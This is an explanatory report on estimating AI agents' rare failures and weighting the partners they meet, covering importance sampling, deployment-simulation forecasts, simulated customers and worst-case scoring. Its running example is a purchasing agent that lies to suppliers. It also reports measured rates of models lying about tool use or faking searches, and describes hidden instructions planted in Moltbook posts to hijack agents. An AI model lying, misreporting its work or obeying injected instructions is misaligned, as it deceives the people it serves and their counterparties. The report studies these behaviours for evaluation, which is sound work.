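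The first step is a model of ordinary traffic, built from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Once a second, the model assigns each simulated background car one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking or acceleration. The probability of each manoeuvre is how often recorded drivers chose it in a similar situation.

The test traffic follows this model most of the time. Every second, the program also calculates a score for each manoeuvre open to each nearby car:

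criticality = probability that a real driver would do it × probability that it would lead to a crash

If any car's total criticality is above a threshold, the program takes control of the car with the highest total for that second. With probability ε, the program samples that car's manoeuvre from the distribution of ordinary driving, and otherwise it samples in proportion to criticality. All the other cars drive normally. Criticality takes into account how likely a manoeuvre is in ordinary driving, which adversarial diversity leaves out, so a manoeuvre that no recorded driver made has a criticality of zero.

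Suppose drivers in a certain position cut in front of the car once in 1,000 times, a crash follows 10% of the time, and nothing else they do is dangerous. The true crash probability in that position is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. With ε at 0.5, the test driver cuts in with probability 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5, or about 0.5, so the test produces a crash about 5% of the time. Each crash has an importance ratio of 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002, and multiplying 5% by 0.002 gives the true probability of 0.0001.

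The tested car's reactions aren't known in advance, so the program estimates the crash probability using a standard driving model in the car's place. If that model is poor, testing takes longer, but the test's final estimate remains unbiased. As long as ε is above zero, any manoeuvre possible in ordinary driving stays possible in the test, so the support condition holds.

Changing so few moves also limits how much the ratios vary. Feng and colleagues show that if a test alters every car's behaviour all the time, the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of cars and time steps. The same problem arises with the supplier that might make a threat in any of 40 replies. Their program altered only 1.7% of nearby cars' manoeuvres when testing one automated car and 1.5% when testing another.

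Each test was a 400-metre drive, and the researchers counted how many tests it took for the margin of error to fall to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

| Tested car | Miles per crash | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

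In the altered traffic, the second car crashed in 4.6% of tests, a figure that would overstate its crash rate nearly 300,000-fold if left unweighted. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates of five types of collision matched those in ordinary simulated traffic, within the margin of error.

Two years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-made score with a neural network that learns when a background car should do something dangerous, and with what probability. The network trains only on the critical moments, less than 1% of the time steps, and is rewarded for making the crash estimate more precise. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. They needed about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would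 have required more than 20 million on each. Overall, the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

However, traffic from one variant of the training gave too low an estimate of the crash rate, probably because the network rarely produced some kinds of crash that would have had very large ratios. An estimate can be unbiased, meaning correct on average over endless repetitions, and still be too low in most runs.

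The more serious objection, raised by peer reviewers of the 2021 paper, is that simulations can differ systematically from real roads. The reviewers also pointed out that no real-world experiment had backed up the proof of unbiasedness, and the researchers agreed that all their experiments had been simulations. The 2023 track tests only partly answer the objection, because they put a real car among simulated drivers, and the paper defines "unbiased" as agreeing on average with the simulation of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in three times in 1,000 and the traffic model has them do so once, the estimated crash rate at that moment will be a third of the true one, however many tests the researchers run.

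The 2021 model could easily contain such errors, because it uses data only from dry highways in daylight and assumes that drivers choose their manoeuvres independently. Modelling drivers is still difficult. A survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, finds that popular simulators mostly use simple rules or replay recorded trips, and fail to capture how drivers interact. Yet driving is an unusually favourable case, with millions of recorded miles and 33 possible manoeuvres, whereas there is no such list of options for a supplier's next email.

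### When the focal agent's own behaviour is rare

Sometimes the partner is ordinary and only the failure is rare, as with the one lie to the friendly haggler in 200 episodes. A language model's output is partly random, so the same input can lead to different outcomes. In 2026, several groups applied importance sampling to this randomness. They kept the input fixed and sampled from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often.

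Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that testing a model with one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

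To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they changed the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then multiplied each result by the ratio of the text's probability under the original model to its probability under the altered sampling process. They also mixed in some of the original model's own word choices, so that any text the original could produce remained possible, as the support condition requires. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

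Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining the model's weights to favour the rare event. On the events that were easiest to verify, for probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. It is still imprecise at that level. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small early model, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They warn that the retrained model may concentrate on the easiest ways for the event to happen and neglect others, which again produces huge ratios.

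In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model instead of an altered one. They start many answers and repeatedly shift computation to the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

If the purchasing company made only its tests with the friendly haggler ten times as efficient, the standard error of the lie rate would halve, from 0.44 to 0.22 percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because these studies typically deal with events rarer than a lie in one of every 200 negotiations.

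A precise estimate for one conversation may also predict the next one poorly. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A lie rate measured with one friendly haggler's exact messages might therefore not hold for another who makes the same offer in different words. The company would have to spread its episodes over many versions of each supplier.

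## How well can the partners met in deployment be known?

Reweighting needs an estimate of how common each kind of partner will be in deployment. The most direct test of forecasting from real partners comes from OpenAI, where the partners were people using ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past conversations using a new model, estimated how often it would misbehave, and checked the estimates against real use after its release.

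### Replaying old conversations

The method, Deployment Simulation, starts from a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model. The program deletes everything that followed each message in its conversation, and the new model writes the next reply. A second model grades that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way.

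A random sample already contains each kind of user in roughly the right proportion, so nobody has to sort users into types or weight the results. Very large samples also make rare users less of a problem. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If the purchasing company had records of 200,000 negotiations, about 980 would be with threateners and 20 with self-saboteurs. There is still a limit, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

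### What the forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI's usual safety tests include deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

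That comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. In three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong, they had produced no extremist content from either model, so they gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the difficult prompts 7 out of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts the team fixed before looking at the outcomes. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two. All 13 cases concern forbidden content, such as hate speech, because the difficult prompts don't cover behaviour such as lying about tools.

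The simulation can also predict the rate itself. Here are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
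| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive, since the rate had tripled. The last, for calculator hacking (using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search), is off by a factor of 21. A guess that the rate would stay the same would have been much closer.

That guess did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably stresses the first group, because large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before the release which behaviours will change that much.

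Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The same grading model produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so if it regularly overlooks some kind of lie, the two numbers can agree and both be too low.

### The users changed less than expected

A forecast can fail because users start having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. This ruled out a change in conversations, so any remaining forecast error had to come from the simulation.

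Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from what serves real users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Web searches and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results keep changing.

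Users' conversations with one model were a decent guide to their conversations with the next. But these models were successive versions of one chatbot over about eight months, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even during a single model's release, weekly misbehaviour rates often varied more than they did between models, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation.

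Outside evaluators can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. The average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent private conversations to 2.44-fold with 100,000 public ones. Using the public chats, the team correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

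Public chat data are useful for predicting behaviour in ordinary chat, but the predictions are much worse for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

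### A partner who can't react

A replayed user's messages are fixed, so they can't change in response to what the agent does. This matters little if the evaluator is checking whether the agent's next reply contains hate speech, but it matters in a negotiation, where the agent's actions affect what the supplier does next.

Suppose the company's old purchasing agent mentioned a rival offer in 4% of negotiations, and the new one does so in 40%. Half of the suppliers who hear about a rival offer ask for proof, and the new agent lies in 10% of its answers to those requests. In real use, it will lie in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2% of negotiations. But only 4% × 0.5 = 2% of the old negotiations contain a request for proof, so the replay will find lies in just 0.2%. The replay will show that the new agent mentions rival offers more often, but the suppliers in it can't respond by asking about them.

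Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns of a ChatGPT conversation didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. That may not hold for negotiations, where the other side has a reason to respond strategically.

Applying the method to coding agents did require simulating reactions, because such an agent can run hundreds of commands and each result affects what it does next. A language model generated the results using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of earlier results. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them. OpenAI has since used simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's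 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A supplier is harder to simulate than a compiler, because a compiler gives the same error message for the same faulty code, whoever submits it, while a supplier may answer differently because he thinks he can get a better price.

### Simulated customers make the job too easy

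The obvious fix is to have a language model play the partner, so that the partner can react. Two studies from 2026 tested how well this works by giving people and language models the same parts to play. Both used τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent has to handle tasks such as changing a booking or processing a return.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers were too helpful, giving all their details at once and seldom complaining when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15%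 of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave the agent lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues think this was because these models couldn't follow the instructions for their parts, so the lower rates don't make them more realistic. Telling another model about the differences from real customers made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

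The benchmark's success rate counts only conversations that leave the final database exactly right, but people considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes. The simulated customers inflate the success rate, but how much they overstate customers' satisfaction is a separate question.

A constant correction wouldn't solve the problem, because simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped shopping tasks by how often GPT-4o completed them with a simulated customer. With Americans as the customers, it completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. The gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably partly due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only five times, and an agent with a true success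 rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

The gap also depends on who the real customers are. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. So an evaluator would need to know the mix of real customers even to correct the simulator.

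The people in both studies were playing a role. A real customer about to lose the price of a flight may well be less patient, which would make the true gap larger.

Checking one simulator against another won't reveal any of this. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua trained a model to imitate replies to Reddit posts. Its score climbed steadily when it was trained on 10,000 replies written by a language model, but barely changed when it was trained on about 10,000 written by people. Replies from different language models tended to be predictable in the same way, while people's replies were much more varied and included plain mockery of the original poster.

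### Who agents meet

A company whose agent will deal with other companies' agents may have no past conversations to replay. It could try to count potential partners in public records instead, but many entries in the existing records aren't really partners.

One such record is ERC-8004, a system on several blockchains that lets anyone register an agent and rate other people's. By mid-May 2026 it had more than 170,000 agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents on the three blockchains they studied had both a valid registration file and a live service. Together, these were roughly 12,000 agents, or 7%. An evaluator who drew co-players at random from the register would mostly draw entries that lack one or both.

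The ratings don't help much in finding the real partners. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fakes. Some of these flags may be wrong, but the median cost of faking a reputation was less than six cents.

Payment records can overstate how much business agents do with others. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 280 days of x402, a system for automatic payments by agents, and reports 136.7 million payments on one blockchain, worth $44.1 million. In 21% of the payments, the money went straight back to the payer or circulated in a closed group. Another 64% were between linked accounts and may be fake trade or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Only 15% demonstrably left the payer's own group of accounts or came from a payer with no known group.

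A purchasing company that took its weights from these payments would conclude that its typical partner is an agent paying itself. The numbers also depend on what one counts. Measured by value, up to 46% of the trade could be genuine, though Ling and colleagues could trace less than half a per cent to a service they could name. The totals change mainly because a few operators switch their payment campaigns on and off, so last month's shares may be a poor guide to next month's.

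The mix can change even faster on a social network. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which accounts were acting autonomously and which were prompted by people, because the software that runs most of these agents activates them at regular intervals. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably prompting them. The rest were unclear. Irregular timing can also have other causes, such as an unreliable server.

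Four accounts had written 32% of all the comments on Moltbook. After the platform intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%. An evaluator who had built a pool of co-players from the early comments would have given about a third of the weight to four accounts that soon produced very little of the activity.

### Partners who respond to the agent

Even perfect records describe only past partners, who were dealing with a different agent or with none. A new agent can change who turns up and how they behave.

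Some partners will be upgraded. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers on average, in a market where the median price was $12. A seller who had tested an agent only with Haiku buyers would earn less than expected once the buyers switched to Opus. Seshadri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. The agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%, although the agent hadn't changed. If the simulation stands in for human customers, that difference is an error in the simulation, but if the real customer is also a language model, upgrading it could change the agent's success rate in the same way.

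Other partners will learn the agent's habits. In the earlier example of friendly hagglers who ask about rival offers, the overall lie rate was 3.0% if a quarter of them asked and 1.1% if none did. If they start asking because they notice it gets them a better price, the lie rate will rise even though the share of friendly hagglers stays the same. None of the field studies above followed a single agent long enough to see whether its partners learned this way, so how quickly it happens is an open question.

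Some people look for agents to exploit. *Project Deal* was a friendly market among colleagues, but Anthropic expects real markets to bring attempts to manipulate agents. Moltbook, a forum for agents, attracted such attempts almost at once. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around the forum's checks on who was an agent, then posted spam and hid instructions in posts to hijack the agents that read them. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory count that found hidden instructions of this kind in 2.6% of the forum's content.

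For the purchasing company, the equivalent change is the rise in threateners from 0.49% to 5% considered earlier. If the added threateners all replace friendly hagglers, the lie rate rises by 0.0451 × (0.30 − 0.005) = 0.0133, from 1.15% to about 2.5%. The result is about the same if they replace every other type in proportion, because the agent rarely lies to any of the common types.

The rise to 5% matters much more than the error from counting threateners in old records. If the company finds five threateners in 1,000 past negotiations, their true share is probably between 0.16% and 1.2%. The table compares that range with the rise, using the same costs per lie as before.

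| Share of threateners | Lie rate | Expected loss per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 1.05% | $6 |
| 0.49% | 1.15% | $16 |
| 1.2% | 1.35% | $37 |
| 5% | 2.5% | $151 |

The counting error barely affects the lie rate, but it changes the expected loss by a factor of about six. More records would narrow that range, but they would not show whether threateners will become more common once it becomes known that threats work.

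A small trial release would give the company better information about its current suppliers. But it could still miss this rise, because few suppliers will have discovered the weakness in the first weeks, so the company would have to keep counting its partners after the full release. If only the shares have changed, it can put the new shares into the old calculation. If the friendly hagglers have learned to ask about rival offers, it needs to test the agent again with hagglers who ask.

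## What can be concluded when the weights are uncertain?

The purchasing agent's lie rate is 1.1% if the company trusts its estimated shares completely, and 80% if it ignores them and looks only at the worst supplier. Most companies have some records but also good reasons to doubt them. An evaluator in that position can assume the worst mix of partners the pool allows, or only the worst mix it finds credible. It can also consider every mix but subtract a penalty for departing from its best estimate.

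### Training against the worst mix

Villin and colleagues use the first approach to train agents. They treat training as a game between a learner, which chooses a policy to raise the average score, and an opponent called nature, which chooses the share of each partner in a fixed pool to lower it. The idea comes from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to an agent that is unsure about its environment.

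Suppose the warehouse pool contains one robot that always goes left and one that always goes right. As before, the focal robot scores 10 if it picks the same door as its partner and 4 otherwise, and it must choose without knowing which partner it has. If it goes left with probability x, it averages 4 + 6x with the first partner and 10 − 6x with the second. At x = 0.5 both averages are 7, so a robot that tosses a coin averages 7 whatever the mix. Nature can also limit any policy to an average of 7 by choosing equal shares. The game therefore has a value of 7, regardless of who chooses first.

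Every such game has a value if the pool and the game are finite. A policy that acts randomly is equivalent to drawing a fixed plan at random before the game starts, and a finite game has only finitely many plans. The average score is then linear in the learner's probabilities and in nature's, so the minimax theorem applies.

The learner's solution guarantees at least the value of the game for any mix of partners from the pool. Training only on the worst mix doesn't guarantee this, because a robot that always goes left also averages 7 when the shares are equal but gets 4 if all its partners go right.

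If the pool also contains a robot that always drops the crate, nature will choose only that robot. Every policy then scores 0, so the learner has nothing to learn from. Villin and colleagues propose letting nature maximise regret instead, which is zero with the crate-dropper because no policy could have done better. The drawback is having to calculate the best achievable score with every partner.

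Training for the worst-case score and training for worst-case regret can produce very different agents. Villin and colleagues tried both on a three-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 4 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The policy trained for the worst-case score mostly defected, which guaranteed it 3 points. But two copies of it playing each other earned 3 points each when they could have earned 12, a regret of 9. The policy trained for worst-case regret kept its regret below 4 with every training partner, but guaranteed only 2.26 points.

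### Results in the kitchen

Villin and colleagues also trained agents for two kitchens in which each delivered soup earns 20 points. The training pool had ten partners that differed in selfishness and caution. They then tested the agents with ten new partners produced in the same way and with the partners in the Melting Pot suite. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Training method | New partners, average score | New partners, worst score | Melting Pot, average score | Melting Pot, worst score |
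|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Equal shares | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

Training for the worst case roughly doubled the worst score compared with equal shares, and it raised the average too. But better weights can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained for the worst-case score also averaged more with the training partners (266.9, against 209.7 for the agent trained on equal shares). The equal-shares agent was trained to maximise that average, so it must have stopped well short of the best possible policy. Villin and colleagues suggest that nature's changing mix made learning easier by working like a curriculum. If so, part of the gain comes from how agents learn and doesn't help someone scoring a finished agent.

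Real partners won't be exact copies of those in the pool, so Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners that behave similarly. To measure how far apart two partners are, they take the situation in which the partners differ most and add up the differences in the probability of each action. If every real partner is within a distance ε of someone in the pool, the worst score with real partners can be lower than the worst score in the pool by at most

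ε × T² × R / 2

where T is the number of steps in the game and R is the largest reward in one step. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and R was 5, so the allowance is 11.25 points. The agent's guaranteed score was only 3 and scores can't be negative, so the guarantee is empty. In practice the agent did much better than that, never averaging below 3 with any of 512 nearby partners. The formula becomes looser still in longer games, because T is squared. It also doesn't protect the average, since all the real partners might resemble the worst one in the pool.

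### Scoring a finished agent

During training, the worst-case weights have to be spread across several partners, because the learner would adapt to any single one. A finished agent can't adapt, and an average is never lower than its lowest entry, so the worst-case weighting puts all the weight on the partner with whom the agent does worst.

The purchasing agent's worst-case lie rate is 80%, with the self-saboteur. If the evaluator removes the self-saboteur from the pool, the rate falls to 30%, and if the threatener is removed too, it falls to 10%. If a search for difficult partners finds a supplier to whom the agent always lies, it rises to 100%. So the evaluator can calculate the worst-case score without estimating shares, but the score depends entirely on who is in the pool.

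### The worst credible mix

An evaluator who has some information about the shares can limit the worst case to shares consistent with that information. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, trace this approach to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who in 1989 described a decision maker who considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst.

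The simplest such set puts a lower and an upper limit on each share. Suppose the company has sorted 1,000 past negotiations by type of supplier and calculated a rough 95% range for each share. To find the worst mix, it starts every type at its lower limit, then raises the types one at a time towards their upper limits, beginning with the type the agent does worst against, until the shares add up to 100%.

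| Supplier | Past negotiations | Credible share | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly haggler | 800 | 77% to 82% | 77% |
| Hard bargainer | 170 | 15% to 19% | 17.8% |
| Promise-breaker | 25 | 1.6% to 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Threatener | 5 | 0.16% to 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Self-saboteur | 0 | 0% to 0.3% | 0.3% |

The lie rate in this mix is 1.7%, and the expected loss is about $37 per negotiation. In the best credible mix, they are 0.9% and $6. The ranges should be somewhat wider, because five separate 95% ranges have less than a 95% chance of all being right.

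These limits account for the small number of records, but not for suppliers learning that threats work. If the company raises the upper limit for threateners to 5%, the worst credible lie rate becomes 2.7% and the expected loss becomes $151. Limits that are too narrow leave the company unprotected, because a guarantee of this kind covers only the distributions inside the set, as *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) stresses in a study of team games.

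Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, replace the separate limits with one number, α. They score a finished model on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. For the purchasing agent, the lie rate is 3.7% in the worst fifth of negotiations and 8.9% in the worst twentieth. They suggest basing α on the smallest group the model must serve well. For a model that predicts blood thinner doses, they set α to 5%, the share of the data that comes from the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

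This works well for groups of patients, but it is a crude way to describe how a mix might change. It lets any type of partner become up to 1/α times as common. With α at 10%, threateners can rise to 4.9%, about what the company fears, but promise-breakers can also rise to 25%. The lie rate is then about 5.5%, mostly because of an increase in promise-breakers that nobody expects.

### A penalty for implausible mixes

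When an evaluator uses a set of credible mixes, a mix just inside the boundary counts fully and one just outside doesn't count at all, although the evaluator probably finds them about equally believable. The alternative is to search for the worst case among all mixes, with a penalty on each mix that grows with its distance from the best estimate.

Write P for the estimated shares, Q for the mix nature chooses, and L(i) for the agent's lie rate with supplier i. The usual charge is the KL divergence,

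KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(i) × log(Q(i)/P(i))

multiplied by a positive number θ. The penalised score is the largest value over all Q of

E_Q[L] − θ × KL(Q, P)

where E_Q[L] is the average lie rate under Q. Nobody has to search through all the mixes, because this maximum equals

θ × log E_P[exp(L/θ)]

To see why, write Z for E_P[exp(L/θ)] and consider the mix Q* with shares P(i) × exp(L(i)/θ) / Z. Rearranging this definition gives

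L(i) = θ × log(Q*(i)/P(i)) + θ × log Z

If we put this into the penalised score, P cancels out and leaves

θ × log Z − θ × KL(Q, Q*)

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two mixes are the same. Nature's best choice is therefore Q*, which gives a score of θ × log Z.

Economists borrowed this criterion from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even if the model of the machine is slightly wrong. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008), Hansen and Sargent introduced it in 2001 for decision makers who have a best guess but don't fully trust it, and θ measures how much they trust it. Hansen and Sargent's formula is for something desirable, so the worst case is a minimum and the penalty has a plus sign. *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni,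 Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) showed that credible sets and the KL penalty are two cases of one general rule, in which each mix has its own penalty. With a credible set, the penalty is zero for mixes inside the set and infinite for mixes outside it.

Here is the purchasing agent's score for several values of θ:

| θ | Penalised score | Self-saboteurs in the worst mix | Lie rate in the worst mix |
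|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 1.1% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 99.6% | 80% |

All four rows use the same test results and the same estimated shares. The formula calculates the weights, but choosing θ still requires a judgement about them.

The jump between the last two rows comes from the penalty for moving weight to the self-saboteur. Moving all the weight there gives a lie rate of 80%. Since the self-saboteur's estimated share is 1 in 10,000, the penalty for doing so is θ × log 10,000, or about 9.2θ. At θ = 0.1 that is 92 points, more than the 80% lie rate, so only part of the weight moves. At θ = 0.05 it is 46 points, well below 80%, so nearly all the weight moves.

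The penalised score of 4.1% is also easy to misread. It is a lie rate of 19%, in a mix where every fifth supplier refuses all deals, minus a penalty of about 15 points, so it isn't the lie rate in any mix the company should expect. Strzalecki points out that because the second form of the formula uses only P, someone who trusted P completely but considered high lie rates disproportionately bad could arrive at the same score. A company that reports 4.1% therefore has to explain whether it doubts its shares or especially dislikes suppliers who bring out many lies.

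A company also cannot reuse a value of θ for a different measure, because θ has the same unit as the score. If L is the expected loss in dollars, θ is in dollars too. At θ = $1,000 the penalised loss is $90 per negotiation, and at $500 it is $545. With loss measured in dollars, the worst mix consists largely of threateners instead of self-saboteurs, because lies to threateners cost more.

### Can data justify the setting?

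Economists often choose θ by checking whether the data could be used to distinguish the worst mix from the estimated one. Suppose an analyst sees the company's records and must decide which mix produced them, when both are equally likely beforehand. The detection error probability is the chance that the analyst chooses wrongly. It is 0.5 if the mixes are indistinguishable and close to 0 if the difference is obvious. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) follows earlier work in accepting a θ only if this probability is at least 0.2.

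Under this rule, the purchasing company could set θ as low as about 0.6 with 1,000 records. The penalised score would then be 1.2%, and the lie rate in the worst mix would be 1.3%. The company could justify a θ of 0.1 only if it had three records or fewer, because four would bring the detection error probability below 0.2.

So the company can rule out the more alarming settings as descriptions of its past business, but it mainly worries that suppliers will change. It could instead base θ on the change it fears. If threateners rise to 5% and the others keep their relative shares, the KL divergence from the old mix is 0.072. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a limit on the divergence determines the penalty. Here, θ is about 0.17.

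The worst mix at that setting has a lie rate of 2.8%, close to the feared mix's 2.5%, but it is a strange mix in which threateners make up only 2.7% and self-saboteurs are more than a hundred times as common as before. KL divergence measures how far the shares move, but not whether anyone has a reason to move them. Threateners profit from the agent's lies and self-saboteurs don't, yet the formula favours self-saboteurs because the agent lies to them most. Limits on individual shares can take such reasons into account, so they work better when the evaluator understands why partners might come or stay away.

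### Partners with a share of zero

The penalty also fails to protect against a partner that the evaluator has ruled out. If P(i) is zero, the term P(i) × exp(L(i)/θ) is zero for every θ, however much harm the partner could do, and any mix that includes that partner has an infinite KL divergence. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) calls this the main limitation of the measure.

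An agent's score can change a lot depending on whether an unusual type of co-player has a very small share or none. At θ = 0.05, the purchasing agent's score is 34% if self-saboteurs are 1 in 10,000 suppliers, 23% if they are 1 in 100,000 and 6% if there are none. A company with 1,000 records, none of them from a self-saboteur, can't tell which of these shares is right. If it uses the shares in its records as weights, it will calculate a score of 6%.

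Giving every known type a small positive share avoids the zero, but at low values of θ the score then depends heavily on an invented number. Credible sets handle unseen types better. The table of limits allowed up to 0.3% self-saboteurs even though the company had never met one, and an evaluator can set such a limit for any type it has tested. Neither method helps with a supplier missing from the tests, and reweighting doesn't either.

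### One number or a curve

A single penalised score doesn't show how much the result depends on θ, and a developer who picks θ after seeing the results can pick a value that makes the agent look good. Hansen and Sargent recommend varying the penalty and studying how the worst-case distribution changes. For the purchasing agent, plotting the score against θ would show that it hardly changes until θ falls to about 0.2, then climbs steeply because of one supplier. Readers who consider that supplier irrelevant could disregard the steep part, which they couldn't do if they were given only the 34% score.

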